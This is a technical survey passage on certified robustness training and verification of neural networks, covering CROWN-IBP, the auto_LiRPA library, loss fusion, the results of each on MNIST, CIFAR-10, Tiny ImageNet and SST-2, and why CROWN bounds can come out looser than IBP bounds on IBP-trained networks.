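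In practice, CROWN-IBP training took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP training. The derivation gave a factor of nine or ten, but the measured factor is smaller partly because training computes the linear bound only during the ramp-up and partly because the larger matrix operations use the GPU more efficiently. The ratio was highest on an MNIST network with three convolutional layers, which took 17 minutes to train with IBP and 61 minutes with CROWN-IBP on one GPU. Training with the convex adversarial polytope took almost 45 hours, even when sped up with random projections. The largest CIFAR-10 network took about 11 hours with IBP and 25 hours with CROWN-IBP on four GPUs.

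The factor $n_L$ is not a problem with ten classes, but it makes training on a thousand classes impractical. The auto_LiRPA library later removed this factor by bounding the loss directly.

### Moving from one bound to the other

The training objective has the same form as the IBP loss, with a weight $\kappa$ on the clean loss. The new element is a weight $\beta$ that mixes the two bounds on the margins:

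$$\kappa\, L(f(x), y) + (1 - \kappa)\, L\Big(-\big[(1-\beta)\,\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline{m}_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}\big],\, y\Big)$$

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the second loss term is an upper bound on the worst-case loss for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Taking the larger of the two bounds for each class would also be valid and at least as tight, but averaging lets training move gradually from one bound to the other. With $\beta = 0$, the objective is exactly the IBP loss.

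Zhang and colleagues usually lower $\beta$ linearly from 1 to 0 while the perturbation radius grows. Early on, the linear bound keeps the loss in a useful range while the weights adapt to tighten the interval bounds. They plotted the average difference between the CROWN-IBP and IBP bounds during training for one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network. The CROWN-IBP bound was much tighter at first, but the difference was close to zero when the radius stopped growing. Switching to IBP then loses little tightness, and the remaining epochs run at IBP speed.

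Training can also keep $\beta$ at 1 throughout. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that linear relaxations over-regularise the network at large radii, so they did this only for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where linear relaxation training had beaten IBP. They based the choice on these earlier results and did not tune it.

The final value of $\beta$ also determines which verifier suits the network. Zhang and colleagues used IBP to verify the networks that ended on $\beta = 0$. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) report in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that full CROWN often gives very loose bounds on IBP-trained networks, so it would have been a poor substitute despite its extra computation. Zhang and colleagues used the CROWN-IBP bound for the 2/255 networks, which training had never adapted to interval bounds.

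### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The main experiments use the three convolutional architectures of the original IBP work, the largest of which has 17 million parameters on CIFAR-10. Each method trained every architecture with three schedules for $\kappa$: 0 throughout, falling from 1 to 1/2, and falling from 1 to 0. The CIFAR-10 runs lasted 3,200 epochs on 32 Google TPU cores, starting with 320 epochs of ordinary training and then a 1,600-epoch ramp-up. Their training radius was 10% larger than the test radius. On MNIST, networks trained at radius 0.4 were tested at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

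For each method, the table gives the result with the lowest verified error on the largest architecture. The IBP figures come from Zhang and colleagues' own runs.

| Dataset and test radius | IBP, clean error | IBP, verified error | CROWN-IBP, clean error | CROWN-IBP, verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.08% | 2.75% | 1.17% | 2.24% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 2.12% | 4.75% | 1.82% | 4.13% |
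| MNIST, 0.3 | 2.12% | 8.47% | 1.82% | 7.02% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 2.74% | 14.80% | 2.17% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39.22% | 55.19% | 28.48% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.43% | 70.81% | 54.02% | 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 68.97% | 78.12% | 66.06% | 76.80% |

CROWN-IBP has the lower verified error in every row and the lower clean error in all but one. 200-step PGD attacks raised the error of the CROWN-IBP networks to 6.05% on MNIST at 0.3 and to 65.42% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so the true worst-case errors are within 1.5 percentage points of the verified ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the PGD error was 40.28%, almost six points below the verified error.

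The MNIST comparison at 0.3 doesn't depend on CROWN-IBP's longer training schedule. CROWN-IBP trained for 200 epochs and IBP for 100, but IBP got worse when trained for 200, and CROWN-IBP reached a verified error of 7.01% in 100. The longer schedule mattered only at 0.4, where it lowered CROWN-IBP's verified error from 12.84% to 12.06%.

At 2/255, the verifier accounts for part of the nine-point improvement. Gowal and colleagues had lowered the verified error of their IBP network by nearly six points just by switching to an exact solver. Zhang and colleagues did not run an exact solver on their network, which might have lowered its verified error as well. CROWN-IBP beat the best earlier linear relaxation result, 46.11%, by only 0.08 points, which is a tie given that a rerun of the same configuration on GPUs gave 45.50%. The clean error did improve, from 31.72% to 28.48%.

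The advantage also depends on the size of the network. For the smallest architecture at 8/255, IBP had a lower verified error than CROWN-IBP with two of the three $\kappa$ schedules (73.04% against 73.51%, and 72.25% against 72.47%). These results contradict Zhang and colleagues' statement that CROWN-IBP beats IBP for every architecture and every schedule.

### Which IBP result to compare with

At 8/255, the size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. The IBP network that Gowal and colleagues published had a verified error of 68.44% under the IBP bound, only 1.5 points above CROWN-IBP's 66.94%. However, Zhang and colleagues report in a footnote that this network was trained with an additional PGD loss, which is missing from the loss function printed in the IBP paper. Gowal and his colleague Robert Stanforth co-wrote both papers, so the correction comes partly from the IBP team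 itself.

The footnote asks readers to compare with 73.52%, the figure for IBP without the PGD loss, which would make the improvement 6.6 points. This overstates it. The 73.52% comes from a run in which $\kappa$ ended at 1/2, a setting that favours clean accuracy, and from an older learning-rate schedule. CROWN-IBP reached 66.94% with $\kappa = 0$ throughout. Comparing runs with the same schedules gives a fairer estimate:

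| Schedule for $\kappa$ | IBP, verified error | CROWN-IBP, verified error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 71.22% | 66.94% | 4.28 points |
| 1 to 1/2 | 72.68% | 69.55% | 3.13 points |
| 1 to 0 | 70.81% | 67.76% | 3.05 points |

On the largest network, then, replacing the early interval bounds with linear ones was worth three to four points.

The extra PGD loss helped about as much. The code repository for Google DeepMind's *Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* includes trained IBP and CROWN-IBP networks. The IBP network for 8/255 has the same clean and verified errors as the published one, so it is presumably the network trained with the PGD loss. It has a lower clean error than the CROWN-IBP network (50.51% against 52.86%) and a lower error under a 20-step attack (60.47% against 63.19%), but a higher verified error (68.44% against 66.70%).

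Comparisons like this one are a problem across the field. Mao, Balauca and Vechev note in *CTBench* that evaluations of certified training methods often use different training schedules and verifiers, and that the hyperparameters are systematically under-tuned.

### Clean error against verified error

CROWN-IBP and IBP can both trade clean error for verified error, so Zhang and colleagues also compared them across a range of settings at 8/255. They trained the largest CIFAR-10 architecture with final $\kappa$ values of 1/2, 1/4 and 0, each combined with 11 starting values, and plotted clean error against verified error. Networks with lower verified error tended to have higher clean error, but the CROWN-IBP networks were better on both measures. At a verified error of 70%, clean error was roughly 45% with CROWN-IBP and 55% with IBP.

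This ten-point difference in clean error is larger than the three- or four-point difference in verified error because each method, when close to its best result, loses a lot of clean accuracy for a small further improvement in verified error. The final value of $\kappa$ affected the trade-off much more than the starting value. Zhang and colleagues recommend lowering $\kappa$ from 1 to 0 by default and choosing a higher final value if clean accuracy matters more.

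### Stability across architectures

CROWN-IBP was meant mainly to make training more reliable. Testing this requires more than a few well-tuned networks, and the comparison covers 35 architectures, each small enough for a single GPU. Zhang and colleagues report the best, median and worst verified error in each group, for ramp-ups of 10 to 60 epochs on MNIST and 30 to 120 epochs on CIFAR-10. The table shows results for the longest ramp-ups.

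| Group of networks | $\kappa$ | IBP: best / median / worst | CROWN-IBP: best / median / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST at 0.3, 10 small | 0 | 10.54 / 12.02 / 20.47% | 8.87 / 11.29 / 16.83% |
| MNIST at 0.3, 8 medium | 0 | 10.43 / 10.83 / 11.99% | 7.46 / 8.47 / 8.57% |
| CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8 medium | 0 | 72.75 / 73.23 / 73.82% | 70.79 / 71.61 / 72.29% |
| CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8 medium | 1 to 1/2 | 74.84 / 75.59 / 97.93% | 73.48 / 74.69 / 76.66% |

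On the medium MNIST networks, the worst CROWN-IBP result is better than the best IBP result. Elsewhere the medians differ by only one or two points, and CROWN-IBP's clearest benefit is in the worst cases. One IBP run on CIFAR-10 failed to train and ended with a verified error of 97.93%, while no CROWN-IBP network in the same group exceeded 76.66%. On the small MNIST networks at a radius of 0.4, with $\kappa = 0$, the medians were 18.89% for IBP and 18.57% for CROWN-IBP, but the worst results were 37.42% and 24.56%.

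Random variation between runs is too small to explain these differences. When Zhang and colleagues trained ten of the MNIST networks five times each with CROWN-IBP, the standard deviation of the verified error at 0.3 was between 0.06 and 0.6 points. They did not report the same test for IBP, so its sensitivity to the random starting weights is less certain than its sensitivity to the architecture.

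More stable training did not prevent overfitting at small radii. When the training and test radii were both 0.1, one MNIST network trained with CROWN-IBP had a verified error of 0.01% on the training images but 5.63% on the test images. A small penalty on the absolute size of the weights lowered the test error to 3.60%, close to the 3.67% of the best network trained with the convex adversarial polytope. Training at 0.2 and testing at 0.1, as in the main experiments, also reduces overfitting.

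## auto_LiRPA: any network graph, and the loss bounded directly

CROWN-IBP had two practical limitations. The available code handled only plain feed-forward networks, so each new architecture needed its own derivation and implementation, and the backward pass took longer with more classes. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi et al., 2020) addressed both. Its library, auto_LiRPA, derives linear bounds automatically for any PyTorch model whose operations it supports. LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, the paper's collective name for CROWN, DeepPoly and related methods. The paper also introduced loss fusion, which bounds the training loss as a single output, so the backward pass carries one row of coefficients instead of one per class.

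Researchers, including some of the same team, had already extended linear relaxation to residual networks, graph convolutional networks, recurrent networks and Transformers, but they wrote separate code for each architecture. Xu and colleagues compare this to the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers had to program gradients by hand for every new network.

### A rule for each operation

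auto_LiRPA treats a model as a computational graph, which is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes each hold a vector. Independent nodes, such as the input image and the weights, take nothing from other nodes. Dependent nodes apply an operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, to the nodes that feed them. The user specifies which independent nodes can vary and within what set, and the library treats the others as constants.

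Each type of operation needs one local rule. In backward mode, the rule bounds a linear function of the node's output by a linear function of the node's inputs. Affine operations and functions of one variable, such as ReLU, use CROWN's rules.

Functions of two variables need planes instead of lines. A Transformer's attention layers, for example, multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If $p$ lies between $l_p$ and $u_p$, and $q$ between $l_q$ and $u_q$, then $(p - l_p)(q - l_q) \ge 0$ and $(p - l_p)(u_q - q) \ge 0$. Multiplying these out gives one plane below the product and one above:

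$$l_q\,p + l_p\,q - l_p l_q \;\le\; pq \;\le\; u_q\,p + l_p\,q - l_p u_q$$

More complicated operations are combinations of simpler ones. A softmax, for instance, consists of exponentials, a sum and a division.

### Backward mode and its queue

In a feed-forward network, backward substitution simply goes through the layers in reverse. In a general graph, a node may feed several others, as happens at every skip connection of a residual network, so the order needs more care. Xu and colleagues keep a lower bound on the output $h_o$ that may involve any node in the graph:

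$$h_o \;\ge\; \sum_i A_i h_i + d$$

At the start, $A_o$ is the identity matrix and everything else is zero, so the bound reads $h_o \ge h_o$. A first pass through the graph counts, for each node, how many of the nodes it feeds contribute to the output. The main pass then works through a queue that initially contains only the output node:

1. Take the next node $i$ from the queue and use its rule to replace $A_i h_i$ with a linear function of the nodes that feed it.
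2. Add the resulting coefficients to those nodes' existing coefficients, add the constant to $d$, and set $A_i$ to zero.
3. Lower the count of each of those nodes by one. If a dependent node's count reaches zero, add it to the queue.

When the queue is empty, only independent nodes have non-zero coefficients, and concretisation turns the bound into a number. The same pass also maintains an upper bound, which has its own coefficients. The soundness proof shows that the procedure visits each dependent node exactly once, after it has visited every node that depends on that node.

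The counts save work and also tighten the bound. Suppose $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with $z$ between −1 and 1, and the output adds two branches of the graph, $2h$ and $-h$. The output equals $h$, so its minimum is 0. Adding the coefficients first gives $h$ a coefficient of 1, and a lower line with slope 0 then gives the exact minimum. Relaxing each branch separately would use the lower line for $2h$ and the chord for $-h$, giving a lower bound of $-\tfrac{1}{2}(z + 1)$, which falls to −1 at $z = 1$.

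Backpropagation has the same structure. It moves from the output to the inputs of the graph recorded in the forward pass, applies one local rule per operation, and adds up the contributions wherever a node feeds several others. The main difference is that a linear bound must hold over the whole set of allowed inputs, while a gradient describes the function at a single point. The rules for nonlinear operations therefore need intermediate bounds, which backpropagation doesn't need. Backpropagation in training also starts from a single number, the loss, whereas a bound on ten logits has ten rows of coefficients.

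The bounds are differentiable functions of the weights, so training can compute a bound with auto_LiRPA and improve it with PyTorch's ordinary backpropagation.

### Forward mode and the hybrids

Forward mode instead starts at the input and, in one pass, bounds every node by two linear functions of the perturbed inputs. Each operation combines the functions of the nodes that feed it, but every neuron needs a coefficient for each perturbed input coordinate. A CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 input coordinates and only ten logits, so backward mode needs far fewer coefficients for the final bound.

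The table gives the order of magnitude of the computation, measured in ordinary forward passes. $D_x$ is the number of perturbed input coordinates, $D_y$ the number of outputs, and $N$ the total number of neurons that need bounds.

| Method | Source of the intermediate bounds | Work |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | IBP | constant |
| Forward | forward mode | $D_x$ |
| Backward (full CROWN) | a backward pass for each layer | $N$ |
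| Forward + backward | forward mode | $D_x + D_y$ |
| IBP + backward | IBP | $D_y$ |

IBP + backward extends CROWN-IBP to general graphs, and Xu and colleagues use it for training. They suggest that forward mode could suit generative models, which may have a small input and a very large output.

An example in their appendix shows why backward mode also tends to be tighter than forward mode. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ range over $[-2, 2]$ and $[-1, 3]$, and the network computes

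$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_1 + 4x_2)$$

$$o = -2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4a - 2b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b)$$

With slope 0 for the lower line of every unstable ReLU, the bounds on $o$ are:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact range | −33 | 18.9 |
| IBP | −56 | 32 |
| Forward | −56 | 24.3 |
| Forward + backward | −42 | 24.3 |

For the lower bound, the chord of the first outer ReLU has slope 0.4375, so this ReLU contributes $-3.5a + 1.75b$ plus a constant. The second ReLU is stable and contributes $2a + b$. Backward mode adds these to get $-1.5a + 2.75b$ before relaxing $a$ and $b$. Forward mode replaces $a$ and $b$ with linear functions of the inputs separately for each outer ReLU before adding, so the contributions can no longer cancel. IBP + backward gives the same bounds as forward + backward here, because IBP computes the same range for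 $4a - 2b$ and also shows that $2a + b$ is never negative.

### Perturbing words and weights

Bound propagation doesn't depend on the shape of the perturbation set until concretisation, where the only requirement is a way to minimise a linear function over the set. For text, Xu and colleagues allow an attacker to replace up to $\delta$ words of a sentence with words from fixed lists of synonyms. The linear bound is then a sum with one term $a_i^\top e(w_i)$ per word, where $e(w_i)$ is the vector that represents word $w_i$ in the network. Let $g_{i,j}$ be the lowest value of the constant plus the first $i$ terms when the attacker has replaced $j$ of those words. The last word is either original or a replacement, so

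$$g_{i,j} = \min\Big(g_{i-1,j} + a_i^\top e(w_i),\;\; g_{i-1,j-1} + \min_{w'} a_i^\top e(w')\Big)$$

where $w'$ ranges over the synonyms of $w_i$. The smallest final value with at most $\delta$ replacements is the bound. Because the terms are independent, one could equally well pick the $\delta$ replacements that lower the sum the most.

Weights are also independent nodes, so the library can bound how much the training loss rises when they change slightly. Xu and colleagues used this to train small MNIST classifiers on a "flat" objective, which bounds the loss over a ball of weights around the current ones. With 10% of the training data in a single batch, the certified upper bound on the rise in loss fell from 4.55 to 1.83. Some of this improvement may reflect tighter bounds rather than a flatter loss. The networks also tended to reach higher test accuracy, especially with large batches,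 but Xu and colleagues caution that side effects of the objective could explain this.

### Loss fusion

Loss fusion replaces the $K$ rows of coefficients that CROWN-IBP needs for $K$ classes with a single row, by making the loss the output of the graph. The cross-entropy is the logarithm of a sum,

$$L(f(x'), y) = \log S(x'), \qquad S(x') = 1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j(x')}$$

The logarithm is increasing, so an upper bound $\overline{S}$ on the sum gives an upper bound on the loss.

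To bound $S$, let $t = -m_j$ and let $l$ and $u$ be the lower and upper limits on $t$. The exponential is convex, so it never rises above its chord on this range:

$$e^t \;\le\; e^l + \frac{e^u - e^l}{u - l}\,(t - l)$$

Replacing every exponential with its chord gives one linear function of the margins. Backward substitution propagates this single row of coefficients to the input, as it does for a network with one output. As with IBP, the number of forward passes needed to compute the bound then doesn't depend on $K$.

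A theorem in the paper compares the result with the usual verified loss. If both methods use the same limits on the margins, then

$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f(x'), y) \;\le\; \log \overline{S} \;\le\; L(-\underline{m}, y)$$

The preprint's theorem statement mistakenly calls $\overline{S}$ a lower bound, but its proof uses an upper bound. In the proof, the usual verified loss is shown to replace each exponential with its largest value, $e^u$. This constant lies above the chord everywhere except at $t = u$, so the chord can only improve the bound.

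The gain comes from dependence between the margins. Suppose there are three classes, and the correct class has margins $x$ and $-x$ against the other two, with $x$ between −1 and 1. Each margin can fall to −1, so separate bounds give a loss of

$$\log(1 + 2e) \approx 1.86$$

This describes an impossible case, because the two margins cannot both be −1. Loss fusion uses the chords of $e^{-x}$ and $e^{x}$, which are $\cosh 1 - x \sinh 1$ and $\cosh 1 + x \sinh 1$. The terms in $x$ cancel when added, which leaves

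$$\log(1 + 2\cosh 1) \approx 1.41$$

This bound is exact because the loss takes this value at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. Bounding the margins separately would give a looser bound, even if each margin bound were exact.

### Where fusion loosens the bound

The theorem assumes that both methods start from the same bounds on the margins, but in practice they do not, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a remark after the proof. Without fusion, CROWN-IBP obtains each $\underline{m}_j$ from a linear backward pass. With fusion, the margins become intermediate nodes, so their bounds come from IBP and are usually looser. Computing linear bounds for them would bring back the $K$ rows that fusion removes.

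The example from the previous section, $m = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(y - 1)$, shows the effect. IBP puts this margin between −0.5 and 2.5, and CROWN-IBP raises the lower limit to 0.25. With only one rival class, the upper bounds on the loss are:

| Method | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|
| Exact worst case | 0.20 |
| CROWN-IBP, margin bounded first | 0.58 |
| IBP + backward with loss fusion | 0.81 |
| IBP | 0.97 |

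Fusion improves on IBP but loses more than half of CROWN-IBP's advantage over it. CROWN-IBP's bound certifies the example because it is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, but the fused bound is not below this threshold.

The fused bound loosens as the interval widens. Suppose IBP only places a margin between −10 and 10, while a linear pass could show that it is at least 0. Bounding the margin first with the linear pass gives a loss bound of 0.69, and IBP gives 10.0. The fused bound is 9.3, because the chord of the exponential is high over this range. Early in training, when interval bounds are loosest, the fused loss can therefore be much closer to the IBP loss than to the CROWN-IBP loss. With many classes, fusion can still be tighter than bounding the margins first, because it uses the dependence between them.

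### Measured time and memory

Xu and colleagues timed training on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, using four Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards with 44 GB of memory in total. The networks included a seven-layer convolutional network (CNN) with batch normalisation and the more elaborate DenseNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt. The table lists seconds per epoch and memory use, with batch sizes fixed at 256 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for Tiny ImageNet.

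| Dataset and network | Ordinary | IBP | Linear bound, no fusion | Linear bound, with fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 11.9 s, 4.4 GB | 22.2 s, 7.1 GB | 56.1 s, 20.5 GB | 33.4 s, 10.3 GB |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 14.8 s, 4.7 GB | 32.4 s, 11.3 GB | 132.7 s, 43.7 GB | 55.8 s, 18.6 GB |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 19.4 s, 7.2 GB | 43.7 s, 13.5 GB | out of memory | 74.8 s, 22.0 GB |
| Tiny ImageNet, CNN | 56.7 s, 4.2 GB | 112.1 s, 7.1 GB | out of memory | 163.3 s, 10.6 GB |
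| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet | 133.1 s, 10.9 GB | 407.7 s, 24.1 GB | out of memory | 635.5 s, 39.1 GB |

On all the networks tested, training with the fused bound took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long per epoch as IBP and about three to five times as long as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, fusion roughly halved the time and memory the linear bound needed. On Tiny ImageNet, the linear bound could run at this batch size only with fusion.

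A second comparison used the largest batch that fitted in memory. Fusion raised the Tiny ImageNet CNN's batch size from 12 images to 600 and cut the time per epoch from 4,344 seconds to 98, making training 44 times faster. ResNeXt trained 47 times faster with fusion. Without it, DenseNet and WideResNet did not fit in memory even with one image per card. auto_LiRPA's *Examples* documentation gives a speed-up of about 50 times, which is closer to these measurements than the paper's claim of a "two-magnitude improvement".

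### Verified errors on images

The image experiments followed the CROWN-IBP recipe, so training ended with IBP alone. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained for 2,000 epochs, including an 800-epoch ramp-up. The IBP baselines used the same networks and settings, and IBP computed all the verified errors. The test radius was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | IBP, clean error | IBP, verified error | Linear bound, clean error | Linear bound, verified error |
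|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 57.95% | 69.56% | 53.71% | 66.62% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 57.21% | 69.59% | 56.03% | 67.57% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 58.07% | 70.04% | 53.89% | 67.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 56.32% | 70.41% | 53.85% | 68.25% |
| Tiny ImageNet, CNN | 78.54% | 87.96% | 78.42% | 87.31% |
| Tiny ImageNet, DenseNet | 78.40% | 86.87% | 77.96% | 85.44% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet | 73.54% | 85.15% | 72.18% | 84.14% |
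| Tiny ImageNet, ResNeXt | 78.94% | 87.70% | 78.58% | 86.95% |

The linear bound lowered the verified error in every comparison, by two to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.65 to 1.43 points on Tiny ImageNet. The smaller gains are hard to interpret because the results include no measure of random variation. Under PGD attack, the Tiny ImageNet networks had nearly equal errors, with slightly lower ones for the IBP versions of DenseNet and WideResNet. On Tiny ImageNet, the linear bound seems to have made the networks easier to verify but not harder to attack.

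The 66.62% verified error on CIFAR-10 was the best published result at the time, but it was only 0.32 points below CROWN-IBP's 66.94% and came from a different network. Fusion clearly saves time and memory, but the comparison can't show whether it raises or lowers the verified error, because Xu and colleagues did not report results for the same network without fusion.

The elaborate architectures did not help on CIFAR-10, where the plain CNN had the lowest verified error. On Tiny ImageNet, the WideResNet beat the CNN by about three points, a larger improvement than the linear bound made over IBP on any network there.

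On downscaled ImageNet, a WideResNet reached a verified error of 91.27% at 1/255 and a clean error of 83.77%. The IBP network of Gowal and colleagues had a verified error of 93.87% and a clean error of 84.04%. The results come from different networks and training set-ups, so they do not isolate the effect of the bound.

### Word substitution in LSTMs and Transformers

Xu and colleagues also trained two small language models, a bidirectional LSTM (a type of recurrent network) and a Transformer, to classify the sentiment of film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. Each had a single layer of width 64. They removed the variance terms from the Transformer's layer normalisation to make it easier to verify. An attacker could replace up to six words with synonyms. The candidates for each word came from its eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space that separates synonyms from antonyms, and a language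 model filtered out those that made the sentence much less likely.

With ordinary training, no method certified more than 0.6% of the sentences for the LSTM. For the Transformer, IBP certified 0.6%, but forward + backward certified 65.0% against one replacement and 38.7% against six. The gap between these two methods was much smaller after certified training.

The next table shows means and standard deviations over five runs after certified training for up to six replacements. "Certified accuracy" is for six replacements.

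| Model and training bound | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IBP | 79.8 ± 1.09% | 76.2 ± 1.67% |
| LSTM, IBP + backward | 79.4 ± 1.47% | 76.6 ± 1.42% |
| Transformer, IBP | 78.4 ± 0.34% | 76.6 ± 0.30% |
| Transformer, IBP + backward | 78.5 ± 0.08% | 77.4 ± 0.19% |

The LSTM's gain of 0.4 points is well within the variation between runs. The Transformer's gain of 0.8 points is larger than the variation, though still small.

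The certified accuracies barely changed with the number of word replacements allowed. The Transformer trained with IBP + backward scored 77.4% whether the attacker could replace one word or six. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) found this odd and hoped it did not indicate a bug. The paper's appendix attributes it to the training schedule. The last epochs use only IBP, which for these models ignores the limit on replacements and computes bounds as if every word could change at once. The networks therefore learn to withstand any number of replacements.

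Keeping the linear bound throughout training restored the expected decline in certified accuracy as the number of replacements grew. A Transformer trained this way for one replacement had a certified accuracy of 77.0% against one replacement and 73.9% against six. Even against one replacement, the version that ended on IBP did slightly better, at 77.3%.

### Use in 2026

auto_LiRPA is now the bound propagation component of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound. Li and colleagues apply it to control systems, where the function to verify usually consists of several parts. To show that a controller $\pi$ brings a system to rest, for example, one can look for a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the resting state, positive elsewhere, and lower after every step. If $f$ gives the system's next state, the last condition is

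$$V(f(x, \pi(x))) - V(x) < 0$$

for every state $x$ in the region except the resting state. $V$, $f$ and $\pi$ may all be neural networks, but the left-hand side is still a computational graph with one output, so auto_LiRPA can bound it over a box of states. If the bound is inconclusive, α,β-CROWN splits the box and tries again, and it can process tens of thousands of smaller boxes in parallel on a GPU. Li and colleagues use the same approach to bound the states a system can reach, to check safety conditions, and to search for the control actions with the lowest total cost. Because the bounds are differentiable, they can also serve as a training objective for the controller and its Lyapunov function.

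## Comparing the bounds on fixed networks

One way to compare bounds is to fix a network's weights and count the test inputs that each method fails to certify. The lowest verified error is then the closest to the true worst-case error. One would expect it to come from CROWN, which keeps dependencies between neurons that IBP discards. On networks trained with IBP, however, Zhang and colleagues found the reverse. They verified small four-layer convolutional networks with IBP, CROWN and the convex adversarial polytope:

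| Dataset and radius | IBP | CROWN | Convex adversarial polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% | 99.98% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 23.49% | 36.85% | 44.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

On MNIST at 0.3, IBP proves that the true worst-case error is at most 10.68%. CROWN therefore fails to verify at least 54% of the test images even though IBP verifies them. The high CROWN figure reflects a loose bound and is not evidence of a weakness in the network.

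### How the lower slope causes the reversal

Zhang and colleagues reported the reversal. Lyu and colleagues attributed it to CROWN's lower bound for an unstable ReLU, which is a line of slope 1 whenever $u > |l|$. As in the earlier two-neuron example, this line allows negative ReLU outputs, which IBP never does.

The error can grow with depth, because a bound that is too low in one layer widens the ranges in the next, where the lower lines can then fall further below zero. A larger perturbation radius also widens the ranges, which fits the growing gap in the MNIST rows.

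The same argument applies to the convex adversarial polytope, whose lower line is parallel to the chord. This line has a positive slope at every unstable neuron, so it drops below zero for negative inputs. For a neuron with inputs between −5 and 1, it reaches −0.83, while CROWN's line has slope 0 and stays at zero. This may be why the polytope does worse than CROWN in every row.

### Linear bound propagation

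Lyu and colleagues wanted to test their explanation on larger networks, but CROWN needed more than 12 GB of memory to verify one CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer network. They therefore developed a variant that needs less memory. For every hidden layer, CROWN substitutes backwards all the way to the input. The variant stops after $v$ layers and inserts the linear bounds already computed for the layer it has reached. With $v = 1$, this becomes linear bound propagation (LBP), which needs only one forward pass through the network.

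The number of layer operations grows linearly with depth in LBP and quadratically in CROWN, because LBP needs coefficients only between the input and each layer, while CROWN needs them between pairs of layers. The *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* prove that LBP is equivalent to auto_LiRPA's forward mode when all the bounding lines have non-negative slopes. LBP therefore misses the same cancellations as forward mode.

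Using LBP for the intermediate bounds and a CROWN backward pass for the output recovers part of this loss. Lyu and colleagues call this method CROWN-LBP, by analogy with CROWN-IBP. On a small MNIST network and one GPU, they measured 0.006 seconds per image for IBP, 0.011 for CROWN-IBP, 0.027 for LBP, 0.032 for CROWN-LBP and 0.25 for CROWN.

They then verified a large IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, once with CROWN's usual slope rule and once with slope 0 for every unstable ReLU. The margin column gives the average lower bound on the margins over 100 test images.

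| Method | Usual rule, verified error | Usual rule, mean margin bound | Slope 0, verified error | Slope 0, mean margin bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 70.10% | 2.1252 | 70.10% | 2.1252 |
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% | −12.016 | 70.01% | 2.1520 |
| LBP | 100% | −245,860 | 70.05% | 2.1278 |
| CROWN-LBP | 99.99% | −151,630 | 69.98% | 2.1521 |

Changing only the lower slope removes the reversal. The usual rule harms CROWN-IBP least, probably because that method takes its intermediate bounds from IBP, so errors in one hidden layer don't widen the ranges in the next. Full CROWN is missing from the table because it exceeded the GPU's memory and took about half an hour per image on a CPU. Its advantage over IBP when the slope is 0 is proved, but has not been measured on this network.

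### What the theorem guarantees

With slope 0 for unstable ReLUs, the lower bounds on each margin always satisfy

$$\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}} \;\le\; \{\underline{m}_{\text{LBP}},\; \underline{m}_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}\} \;\le\; \underline{m}_{\text{CROWN-LBP}} \;\le\; \underline{m}_{\text{CROWN}}$$

The theorem does not order LBP and CROWN-IBP relative to each other.

The proof starts from the fact that CROWN reduces to IBP when it bounds every ReLU by two constants, its lowest and highest possible outputs. These bounds are lines with slope zero, so all the coefficients become zero after one step of backward substitution. The remaining constant equals the IBP bound.

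Replacing IBP's constants with tighter lines at every neuron should give a tighter bound on the output. For an unstable ReLU, the lower line of slope 0 is the same as IBP's lower constant, and the chord never rises above IBP's upper constant $u$ within the neuron's range. For a stable ReLU, CROWN uses the exact function.

This step needs a condition, because a line that is tighter than another within the range $[l, u]$ may be looser outside it. For inputs above $u$, for example, the chord rises above the constant $u$. The proof therefore requires that bounding each hidden layer with the looser lines gives limits no wider than the $l$ and $u$ already in use. IBP meets this condition with equality, because its constant lines reproduce its own intermediate bounds.

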